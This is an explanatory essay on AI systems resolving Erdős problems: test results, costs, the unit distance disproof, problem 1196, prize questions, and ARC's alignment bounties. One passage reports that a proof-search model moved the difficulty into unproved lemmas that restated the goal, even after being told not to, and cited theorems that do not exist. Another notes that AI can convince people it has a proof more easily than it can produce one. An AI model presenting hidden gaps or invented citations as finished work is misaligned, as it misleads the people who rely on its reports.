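These sums have gaps wherever a power of 3 lies close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest member of the first set below 243 is 121, and the largest member of the second below 256 is 85. These add up to 206, and the next sum is 243, so the sums miss every number from 207 to 242. The system proved that such gaps thin out the sums at one scale after another, and that the share therefore gets arbitrarily close to zero for some values of N. In one session, it reduced most of the difficulty to a single statement, which AlphaProof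 could not prove. It then split that statement into three simpler ones, and AlphaProof proved them all.

The system proved or disproved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5 per cent. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine belong to seven problems, two of which account for two statements each, and that the proofs clearly resolved four of the seven. The catalogue now marks a fifth as solved, although one reading of part of it remains open. For one of the last two problems, the system settled two of three parts, and for the other it settled a variant of the main question.

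Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at a random sample of the failures. The system often moved the whole difficulty into an unproved lemma that restated the goal in slightly different words, even after they told it not to. It also relied on theorems that it called established but that did not exist. A human grader would have had to spot these flaws in an ordinary proof, but Lean rejects any proof with a gap.

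The same system proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, or 8.9 per cent. Gemini had selected those conjectures partly because they looked suitable for automated proof, so the success rate depends on the selection as much as on the system's ability.

### What "a few hundred dollars" covers

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of resolving the nine statements at a few hundred dollars per problem. This is not the price of solving Erdős problems in general, because their detailed cost figures come from later runs on the nine statements the system had already solved, and cover only the runs that found a proof. Those costs ranged from less than $25 for one part of problem 741 to around $1,000 for some versions of the system on problem 152. They exclude AlphaProof, which added about $60 per problem.

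None of this includes the 344 failed searches. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which problems were tractable was "itself a significant computational investment", but do not give the total.

Nine of the 353 searches succeeded, or about one in 39. As a rough estimate, if the average search cost $300, all 353 would have cost $105,900, or nearly $11,800 for each statement resolved. Including $60 a search for AlphaProof raises this to about $14,100, or about $25,400 for each of the five problems that the catalogue now counts as solved. The real figures may well be higher, because a successful search stops as soon as it has a proof, while the failed ones could continue for 3,000 sessions.

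In later runs, a much simpler version of the system, without AlphaProof or the ranking, surprisingly also proved all nine statements, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the versions only on those nine, so their comparison doesn't show whether the simple version would have solved any of the other 344. Versions that used smaller Gemini models solved none of the nine.

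The test does well on Tao's criteria for failures and human help. Nobody guided the searches, though people did correct the wording of two statements after the system had proved versions that used the wrong notion of density. The system then proved the corrected versions too. Tsoukalas and colleagues disclosed only part of the cost. As for earlier literature, they started from problems listed as open, and their results were logged on Tao's wiki, where others could look for older proofs.

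### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom used to criticise people for treating his catalogue as a benchmark, because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. Many of those that AI had solved were obscure questions that needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He made an exception for three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture. He and Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath Erdős to try to pick out the hard and interesting problems before anyone solved them.

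Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. He included a problem only if he thought a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Many of the problems never had a prize, but the list includes some of Erdős's best-known prize problems, such as the happy ending problem and the questions about reciprocals and distinct distances. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

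Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no human help or internet access, but could use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. As in the second Google DeepMind test, only a Lean proof counted.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. It disproved problem 74, on colouring infinite graphs, for $218, and proved problem 126, on the prime factors of sums, for $247. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resolved none. GPT-6 Astra's result can't readily be compared with the formal proof search's 2.5 per cent, because the model was newer and the problems were harder.

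Because OpenAI had not yet published a price for GPT-6 Astra, the testing software priced the model at roughly half the eventual rate. The unsuccessful attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the eventual rate. This excluded the disproof of the subset sums conjecture, which had cost $405.

Requiring Lean proofs may make the models look weaker than they are. A model can find a correct argument and then run out of money while formalising it, especially if the argument needs a theorem missing from Lean's library. According to Epoch AI, the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean. A bounty that accepted only Lean proofs would be easy to judge, but the solver would have to do the formalising.

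Of the three tests, this one answers Tao's objections most fully. Adamczewski and Bloom disclose the failures, the budget and the software, and nobody guided the models. They also object that people seldom try different models on the same problems, which their test does. They can only partly address overlap with earlier work. No solution to any of the 68 problems was known when they chose the list, so the models could not have memorised one. But they accept that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, and that experts may take a long time to judge how new a proof is.

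### More attempts, and more solutions

Adamczewski and Bloom also let GPT-6 Astra try again, often with more money or a different setup. These attempts don't count towards its score. It resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
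| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Most of the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra failed to resolve got between two and five attempts each, 172 in total. The table suggests that the model could solve some problems on every attempt, that solving a few others depended on luck or budget, and that most were beyond it. A sponsor who paid for only one attempt at each problem would have missed some answers, but further attempts at the rest would mostly have wasted money.

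Other people soon solved more of the problems. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 (25 per cent) had been solved, including the five above, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI released many of these solutions on 6 October. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) counts 722 papers in that release, addressing 372 open problems across mathematics.

The 3 per cent figure is for one model with one attempt and $300 per problem, while the 25 per cent figure from two months later includes anyone's solution at any price, so the rise doesn't measure how much the models improved. But Bloom had fixed the public list of 68 problems before any of these solutions existed, so nobody could have selected the problems afterwards to make AI look good, which makes even uncontrolled successes more informative.

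A sponsor who in August 2026 had promised $500 for each of the 68 conjectures would have owed $8,500 for the 17 solutions by the end of October, however people obtained them. At the rate of 0.8 per cent a year estimated from Chung and Graham's payments, the sponsor would have expected to owe less than $100 for those three months. Solutions may also arrive in groups. For example, seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, and Bloom admits that one new insight could in principle settle all seven, though he would find this surprising.

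### The price of an attempt and the size of a prize

The 20 prizes on UC San Diego's list of graph theory problems average $311, almost exactly the budget for one attempt in FrontierMath Erdős. The table compares the average prize with the cost per success, including failed attempts.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average prize on the UC San Diego list | $311 |
| One attempt in FrontierMath Erdős | up to $300 |
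| One resolution there, at one attempt per conjecture | about $10,000 |
| One resolution over all of Epoch AI's attempts | about $44,000 |
| One statement resolved in the formal proof search, assuming $300 a search | about $11,800 |

Adamczewski and Bloom give the $10,000 figure, which they consider modest for an important open problem. The $44,000 figure is their total spending of just over $220,000 divided by the five conjectures resolved. It is higher mainly because they kept paying for new attempts at problems that GPT-6 Astra never solved.

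An attempt that costs $300 and has a 3 per cent chance of winning a $311 prize would bring in about $9 on average. The prize would have to be about $10,000 for the solver to break even, and Erdős offered that much only for a couple of his hardest problems. A search through Bloom's 68 conjectures would not be worth paying for in the hope of winning ordinary Erdős prizes.

A solver who can guess well which problems a model can solve before paying for a full search has a large advantage, because most of the money goes on finding that out. GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 cost an average of about $159 each, and its four proofs of problem 126 about $211 each, so a $311 prize would have covered either. A $500 prize would also have covered the cheaper of the two disproofs of the subset sums conjecture, with $95 left over, but not the other.

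These costs probably do not determine whether AI companies work on Erdős problems. Google DeepMind and Epoch AI ran their tests to learn what the models could do, and a few $500 prizes would have made little difference to their budgets. A prize might matter more to a student or hobbyist who has one promising idea and enough money for an attempt or two.

A sponsor who wants an answer could also pay for attempts directly. At the rates in the first FrontierMath Erdős run, $10,000 would buy about 33 attempts and, on average, one resolution. The same sum could instead back 20 bounties of $500, and the sponsor would pay only for problems that someone solved. The bounties look cheaper because solvers pay for every failed attempt, but they will do so only if they have some reason besides the prize to try.

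## Individual problems solved with AI, and the effect on the people who work on them

Success rates do not show whether anyone wanted the answers. In spring 2026, AI models resolved two Erdős problems that good mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. One was about distances between points, and the other was about whole numbers that do not divide each other. Both cases are unusually well documented, including who checked and rewrote the proofs.

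### How many pairs can be one unit apart?

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of n points spaced one unit apart has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid has almost 2n. A 23 × 23 grid, for example, has 529 points and 1,012 pairs.

Shrinking the grid can produce more pairs of points one unit apart. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) divides the coordinates by √5. Because 1² + 2² = 5, two points are now one unit apart whenever a knight's move in chess connects them. A point far from the edge has eight such partners instead of four, and the grid has 1,848 pairs. Dividing by √65 instead gives 16 partners, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². The total rises to 2,536, even though many of the longer moves lead off the grid.

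Erdős used the same idea on larger grids. The best numbers for this are products of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13, 17 and 29. Each additional prime doubles the number of partners but multiplies the number of points the grid needs by roughly that prime, so each successive doubling requires the grid to grow by a larger factor. The number of pairs grows like n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c, and the exponent approaches 1 as n grows.

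Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows. Using the fact that two circles cross at most twice, he could prove only that it never exceeds 1.5 for large n. Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter lowered this bound to 4/3 in 1984, and nobody has improved it since.

In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and in 1995 he offered $500, as Bloom recounts in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, wrote in the same paper that probably everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. By contrast, perhaps nobody had seriously tried problem 124.

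### How the counterexample works

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The proof shows that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart.

The construction treats each point as a complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Two points are one unit apart if their difference is a number of size 1. The aim is to find many such numbers, or steps, and a set of points in which many pairs are one step apart.

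The steps come from factorisation. Although 5 is prime among the ordinary whole numbers, it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has size 1. Each further prime that factors this way adds a choice between two factors, which doubles the number of steps.

Erdős in effect kept one number system and used more and more primes. The AI proof fixes the primes and uses larger and larger number systems, built, for example, by adding numbers such as √5 and √13. In a suitable system, a single prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors instead of one. This gives f choices, so the number of steps can grow exponentially with f.

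The number of points also grows exponentially with f. As an invented example, suppose that raising f by one doubles the number of steps and multiplies the number of points by 1,000. Each point then has about n^0.1 partners however large n becomes, so the exponent stays near 1.1 instead of falling back to 1.

Larger systems present two obstacles. First, the factors of a prime need not be actual numbers, so not every combination of them gives a step. Mathematicians sort the combinations into classes, and any two from the same class together give a step. If there are far more combinations than classes, some class must contain many of them, just as sorting 1,000 letters into ten pigeonholes puts at least 100 in one. The number of classes therefore must not grow too fast. The second obstacle is that the system's whole numbers can become so thinly spread that a set of the right size would contain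 too few of them.

Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build an endless tower of number systems that meets both conditions. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna later showed that chosen primes can keep splitting all the way up the tower.

Finally, the proof returns to the plane. A number in one of these systems has f complex coordinates, so it is a point in a space of 2f dimensions. The proof takes all the suitable numbers in a large window of that space and plots one coordinate of each. In the systems it uses, a number with size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them. Each step therefore moves a point by only one unit in every coordinate, so enough steps stay inside the window.

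### Better bounds, and other models

The model's proof did not include a value for δ. Alon and colleagues simplified the proof so that it needs only one splitting prime, 101, and obtained a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With a δ that small, n^δ reaches 2 only when n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) improved every step and raised δ to 0.014.

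Others then worked on the choice of primes and parts of the argument. The table combines dates and figures from *Erdős unit distance exponent*, an online record of the bounds, with a later figure from Emmerich.

| Date in 2026 | Found by | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | OpenAI's model | above 1, amount not given |
| May | Alon and colleagues | 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| May | Sawin | 1.014 |
| About 25 May | Naslund, with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1.0358 |
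| June | Contributors to the website MathOverflow | above 1.036 |

Sawin also showed that this method cannot raise the exponent above about 1.243, so closing the gap to 4/3 would need either another construction or a better upper bound.

Other AI systems soon reached similar ideas. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system using Gemini 3.1 Pro that arrived at the main structure of the proof after 15 rounds of exploration without internet access. Anthropic's *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent* refutes the sharper form of the 1946 conjecture, which predicted the growth rate of Erdős's grid. But its gain over the grid fades as n grows, so it leaves open the weaker form, for which Erdős offered $500. If only Anthropic's result had appeared, someone would have had to tell its finders that it didn't qualify for the prize.

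### Why people had missed it

Bloom thinks a human would have needed an unlikely combination of habits and knowledge to discover this. A good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős kept saying was true, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough about them to see that the necessary towers existed.

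The second condition affects how a sponsor should word a bounty. Erdős offered the same $500 for either answer, but he also said publicly which answer he expected, and most people seem to have believed him. Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it. Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read the model's reasoning, noted that the model had spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. Equal prizes were evidently not enough to get people to do the same. A sponsor who doesn't know the answer might do better to ask a neutral question than to publish a conjecture.

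Will Sawin pointed out a mathematical reason for the third condition. The improvement appears only when the number systems keep growing. Replacing Erdős's system with any other fixed one and adding more primes gives his bound again, so a careful person who tried a few examples would have concluded that the choice of system did not matter.

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had looked for a counterexample, at Boris Alexeev's suggestion, using systems of limited size. He had thought of letting them grow, but he called that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out and takes a lot of time to explore. He thinks AI may be better able to persist with such constructions without getting overwhelmed.

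Melanie Matchett Wood, another number theorist, believes that the experts who wrote the *Remarks* could have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together a month earlier and told them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to. Her claim can't be tested, and Tsimerman warns that finished proofs always look more obvious than they were. But if Wood is right, a meeting between two groups of specialists would have helped more than a reward. A $500 prize could hardly have paid for such a meeting, though a sponsor could arrange one directly.

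### Why Gowers was relieved

When Gowers first heard the news on a video call, he thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it, and he felt relieved.

His reason was that a proof would probably have required a major new idea, as Guth and Katz's work on distinct distances had. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by "trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky", though he does not say this happened. He suggests comparing proofs by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct them. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use ever larger number systems while keeping the primes small. He suspects Guth and Katz's proof would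 need a much longer series, but calls this wild speculation.

Gowers still said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. He also expected AI to solve many problems soon that would be harder to explain away. Later figures suggest that most of AI's successes are proofs rather than counterexamples. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* covers mathematics papers from March to August 2026 that disclosed a substantial use of AI. These papers reported settling 510 named open problems, 329 by proving the conjecture and 181 by disproving it. Disproofs make up 35 per cent of these, compared with 29 per cent of the proofs and disproofs in Bloom's catalogue. Three of GPT-6 Astra's five successes in Epoch AI's tests were also proofs.

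Bloom had a similar reservation about how much the answer taught mathematicians. He gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether they now understand geometry better. The construction showed that number theory is more useful in geometry than they had suspected, but it didn't introduce the new geometric tools that a proof would probably have needed.

It did quickly help with another old conjecture of Erdős's, about the sums and products of pairs from a set of numbers. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives seven different sums and nine different products, and the conjecture says that for large sets at least one of the two counts must be nearly as large as the square of the set's size. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove this for real numbers. The version for whole numbers is still open. Bloom (2026) explained both constructions to other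 mathematicians in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields* on 31 May, eleven days after OpenAI's announcement.

### Who would get the $500?

Bloom wrote that one can "unambiguously" say that AI has solved a $500 Erdős problem. It is less clear whether anyone can collect the money. The offer is in print and covers a disproof, and the Combinatorics Foundation's conditions do not exclude a company. But the Foundation also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) points out that the original paper names only "OpenAI" as its author. A journal would have to accept that or ask the company to name people.

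OpenAI could name several possible recipients of the prize. Lijie Chen used the model to produce the proof, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked it. The *Remarks* has nine authors, and if all twelve people shared the prize equally, each would receive about $42. The Foundation might instead decide that only the discovery counts, and it would then have to consider whether Chen discovered anything.

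There is no public sign that anyone has had to decide. OpenAI mentioned Erdős's prize in its announcement but did not claim it, and Quanta Magazine's account three months later mentions neither a claim nor a payment. The prize can hardly have affected the company's decision to try the problem, but it may have helped indirectly, because Bloom could cite it as evidence of how much Erdős had cared about the question.

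### Problem 1196 and a single prompt

About a month before OpenAI's announcement, Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, solved problem 1196 with one prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he did not know the problem's history and was trying Erdős problems on an idle afternoon. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model worked for about 80 minutes and took another 30 to write up the result.

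The problem is about primitive sets, sets of whole numbers above 1 in which no member divides another. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a. The set {2, 5, 9, 21}, for example, scores about 0.91. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores higher than the set of all primes. Problem 1196 asks about primitive sets whose members are all larger than some number x. Erdős, András Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that the highest possible score for these sets approaches 1 or less as x grows. Heise's *Creative solution* reports that the best earlier bound, which Lichtman published in 2023, was about 40 per cent too high.

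GPT-5.4 Pro's proof uses a random process that starts with a large number and gradually removes its prime factors. One path might go from 60 to 30, then to 15, 5 and 1. Every number on a path divides the ones before it, so a path can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities that a path contains each member therefore add up to at most 1. With suitable odds for each step, these probabilities are close to the terms in Erdős's score, so the score can exceed 1 by at most a fixed multiple of 1/log x.

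Such processes, known as Markov chains, are standard in probability theory. Terence Tao told Scientific American that people who had worked on the problem all began with the same moves and made "a slight wrong turn at move one". They had translated the question into continuous mathematics, while the model worked with whole numbers. Tao thought that the problem might have been easier than people expected, but that the link to Markov chains could be useful well beyond it.

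Price could not judge the proof himself, so he sent it to Kevin Barreto, his collaborator on problem 728, who saw that it was important and alerted specialists. Lichtman described the raw output as "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Tao shortened the argument, and the result has also passed a check in Lean. In May, Price and Barreto published a paper on the result with Tao, Lichtman and others.

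This is probably the best recent example of how an open list of questions can help an outsider. Price needed only a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which an AI researcher had given him, and a friend who could recognise a good answer. He did not need a university post or knowledge of the field. The published accounts do not mention a prize and include little about his failures. Heise quotes Tao's warning about "survivor bias" in such reports.

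### The August and October releases

Until May, Bloom was surprised that most new AI results on his site came from hobbyists and students using public models, even though the companies had better ones. The companies have since produced far more results. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten results from its then unreleased Astra model, three of which were solutions to Erdős problems. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that all ten came with Lean proofs.

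The October release was much larger, with 722 papers. According to Liu, OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which makes its success rate about 9 per cent if all the results hold. The model also made progress on the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, number 508 in the catalogue, which asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. The answer was known to be five, six or seven, and the model proved, with a check in Lean, that five are not enough.

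Li and Su (2026) have already built on that proof. In *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points with no unit distance*, they used one of its theorems to study how many points one can always choose from a set so that no two are one unit apart. They showed that for some large sets, this is at most 24.7 per cent of the points in the limit. Their argument has a Lean proof too.

People have solved only one of the three problems with prizes above $1,000, the one on prime gaps. The $5,000 question about reciprocals was still open in October 2026. The third problem asks for a formula for the size of the largest set without an evenly spaced run of a given length. Such a formula would also settle the question about reciprocals, so its $10,000 prize was presumably unclaimed too.

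AI has resolved at least two of the $500 problems, on unit distances and subset sums. Sawin explained in the *Remarks* why the new method for unit distances does not work on the similar-looking $500 question about distinct distances. A prime that doubles the number of steps in the unit distance problem would reduce the number of distinct distances only slightly, by about 1 per cent for the prime 101, which is too little to offset the disadvantage of using a larger number system.

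### Amateurs arrive and professionals leave

Wouter van Doorn, the customer service worker who had collaborated with Tao through the site, took six months off work in 2024 to do mathematics while he was still better at it than AI. He now says many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI". He told Quanta Magazine that he still enjoys understanding, simplifying and generalising the ideas it gives him. He used to struggle alone in his room, but now people write to him with ideas and ask him to join them. Barreto has said he will join OpenAI.

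Alon, by contrast, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer tries to solve Erdős's problems because he sees "no point anymore" now that AI can solve them. He estimates that he has solved a few dozen. Tao has also stepped back from the Erdős problems community to concentrate on his own work. In July, the day he received the Fields Medal, Tsimerman announced that he was leaving academia for OpenAI.

These are a few prominent people, and Alon himself expects many good mathematicians to use AI. But his decision suggests that making attempts cheaper can also make a problem less rewarding to solve. If part of the reward for solving an Erdős problem was being the person who had managed it, cheap AI solutions reduce that reward, and another few hundred dollars would not restore it. A sponsor who relied on a problem's prestige to attract experts could find them losing interest just as more amateurs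 arrive who need experts to check their proofs.

### Who reads the proofs?

Bloom says more and more people are posting papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI found the proof, checked it and wrote the text. "No human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he told Quanta Magazine. The people who post them often lack the training to check the output.

The unit distance proof was much easier to check. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he was soon convinced. Victor Wang, another author of the *Remarks*, thinks the checking went smoothly because the argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on a longer one. OpenAI also had an exciting result and could call on well-known specialists. An unknown person with a 150-page solution to a minor problem has little chance of getting the same attention.

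OpenAI's October release shows that companies can also produce more than people can easily check. Liu reports that about half the manuscripts were unverified when they appeared. Within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. OSVerify, an AI checker that Liu helped develop, found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints examined in one comparison. A mistake in a paper doesn't necessarily make its theorem false, but someone still has to check whether it does.

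Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. The work of checking entries for a bounty would therefore grow with the number of plausible submissions, which could rise very quickly once there is money to win. Requiring Lean proofs would remove most of the false ones, though the sponsor would still have to check that the formal statement correctly expressed the problem.

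### Finding a proof is only part of the work

Wood also objects that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite earlier work with closely related ideas. If a person left out such references, colleagues would assume that they had not known the work and had found the ideas independently. That assumption makes little sense for a model trained on much of the literature. Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected an AI company to use their papers for a headline result that could also bring it money. According to Liu, researchers said after the August release that key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

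A bounty for the first solution avoids these questions by paying whoever submits it. The table shows how much of the work on the two problems would go unpaid under that rule.

| Work | Unit distances | Problem 1196 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the proof | OpenAI's model, which Chen ran | GPT-5.4 Pro, which Price prompted |
| Checking it | Sellke, Sawhney, Litt and others | Specialists, and a check in Lean |
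| Simplifying it | Sawin, Wang and others | Lichtman and Tao |
| Explaining it | Alon and colleagues, Bloom, Tao | Lichtman, Tao and their co-authors |

Only the work in the first row would earn a prize. Tao's explanation of the unit distance proof, *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (What's new, 2026), appeared on his blog in July, when the problem was no longer open, so it could not have earned a prize under Erdős's terms. Yet most readers will probably learn more from explanations like his than from the original paper.

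Erdős had less reason to pay separately for an explanation. A mathematician who spent months finding a proof usually understood it and wrote it up for others, so one prize covered most of the work. Price, however, found a correct proof that he could not explain. A sponsor who wants to understand the proof, as well as know whether the conjecture is true, may now have to keep some of the money for whoever makes the proof readable.

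## Small bounties on exact questions in alignment theory

Most alignment prizes reward good work on a broad topic. For example, the research organisation ALTER offered $50,000 in *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* for the best substantial contribution to one research agenda before October 2023. The closest counterparts to Erdős's prizes, modest sums for answers to exact questions, come from just two sponsors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, offered bounties on two mathematical questions in 2023, and the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell offered bounties on two more in 2025.

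### Filling in the gaps in a matrix

ARC wants to predict what a neural network will do by reasoning about its internal structure. To do this, it is looking for a heuristic estimator, a procedure that takes some partial calculations about a quantity, such as the variance of a network's output, and returns a best guess. Further calculations can change the guess, but ARC wants even the early guesses to make sense. For example, an estimate of a variance should never be negative, because a variance can't be.

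This requirement leads to a question about matrices, which are tables of numbers. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if vᵀMv is at least 0 for every list of numbers v. Tables of correlations always have this property, because vᵀMv is then the variance of a weighted sum. A partly filled correlation table may be impossible to complete. Suppose the correlations between p and q, q and r, and r and s are all 0.9. The correlation between p and s must then be at least 0.216. A table that gives it as 0 cannot be completed, although each entry is a valid correlation on its own.

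ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for an answer to either of these questions:

- Given m entries of an n × n matrix, including the diagonal, can one tell in time Õ(nm) whether it has a positive semidefinite completion?
- Given an n × n matrix A and at least about n entries of AAᵀ, can one find a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with those entries in time Õ(nm), where m is the number of entries?

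The symbol Õ means that the running time may include extra factors that grow only as a power of a logarithm. In the second question, AAᵀ is a valid answer, but computing it in full takes too long. With 1,000 rows and 5,000 given entries, nm is 5 million, while the schoolbook method for the full product needs about a billion multiplications. ARC wanted to know whether some other completion can be found much faster.

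ARC offered the same sum for a fast algorithm as for a proof that none exists, and the proof could rest on any hardness assumption already in the literature. Each offer lasted three months, or until someone solved the problem. ARC expected a correct solution to be about as easy to check as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It warned that it might apply a higher standard if it received more than five incorrect proposals. These terms are much more detailed than the one sentence Erdős usually used, and each prize was ten times his usual $500.

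Nobody fully answered either question. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results*, which Paul Christiano published on 20 December 2023, announced three awards of $500 for partial work. One went to Elad Hazan, who solved a related problem and pointed ARC to a relevant paper. Another went to Shalev Ben-David, who reduced the task to computing a known quantity called the gamma-2 norm. The third went to Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos for a forum comment.

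Stavrianos posted their argument under *Prizes for matrix completion problems*. One natural way to complete a matrix is to put a zero in every gap. The result is positive semidefinite only if its smallest eigenvalue is not negative, and Stavrianos doubted that anyone could check this to high precision as fast as ARC wanted. They acknowledged that this suggested the original problem was hard but did not prove it. Filling the gaps with zeros can fail even when another completion works. For example, if p and q have a correlation of 0.9, and so do q and r, then p and r cannot have a correlation of 0 but can have one of 0.81.

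ARC concluded that the problems were hard and that it had probably not overlooked a simple solution. It stopped expecting an estimator whose guesses for vᵀAAᵀv would be non-negative for every v at once. Instead, it would ask for a non-negative guess for a particular v once the estimator had a proof covering that v. ARC also relaxed the requirement because its researcher Eric Neyman had proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast estimator could satisfy a similar requirement along with ARC's other conditions. ARC paid $1,500 in prizes for a contest that did not produce the answer it had asked for but contributed to a change of research direction.

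Christiano guessed that an algorithm with a weaker guarantee was possible, but thought even that would be challenging. The two guarantees differ in how the running time depends on the permitted error ε. ARC wanted it to depend only on log(1/ε). If ε is one millionth, log₂(1/ε) is about 20, while 1/ε is a million. On 8 January 2024, less than three weeks after the results, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) gave solutions whose running time depends on a power of 1/ε. ARC's questions had thus produced a new result after the contest closed.

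### A precise conjecture without a prize

ARC has also published an alignment conjecture with no bounty, in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper starts from Timothy Gowers's proposal that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but if 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits instead of 10, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

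ARC tried to turn this into a statement about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations on 0s and 1s. A reversible circuit never sends two different inputs to the same output. For such a circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

A circuit that behaved like a random shuffle would almost never have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs qualify, and roughly a thousand of them would be expected to produce such an output. The chance that none does is about e^(−1024), or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has the property, for the obvious reason that it turns the zeros at the end into ones.

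The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program V that takes a circuit and a hint. Every circuit with property P must have a reasonably short hint that makes V accept. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no hint can make V accept. The hint serves as an explanation, but it can be weaker than a proof because V may accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as such circuits are rare among random ones. If V had to reject all circuits without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

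ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained neural network also has a very surprising property, which is that it makes far better predictions on its training data than a random network would. ARC hopes to find explanations of such behaviour that a computer can use to estimate the risk of rare failures or notice when a network produces its answers in an unusual way. If the conjecture proved false, ARC might lose confidence that such explanations exist and change its research direction.

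ARC took several attempts to word the conjecture. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. But V could then run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it saw only 1s, so the conjecture would have been true without anyone explaining anything. Many natural kinds of random circuit also give the same output on almost every input, so a circuit that always outputs 1 would not be a surprising coincidence. ARC then tried circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros, but this fixed only the sampling problem. Reversible circuits seem to fix both problems. ARC says it would revise the statement again if someone found another trivial solution.

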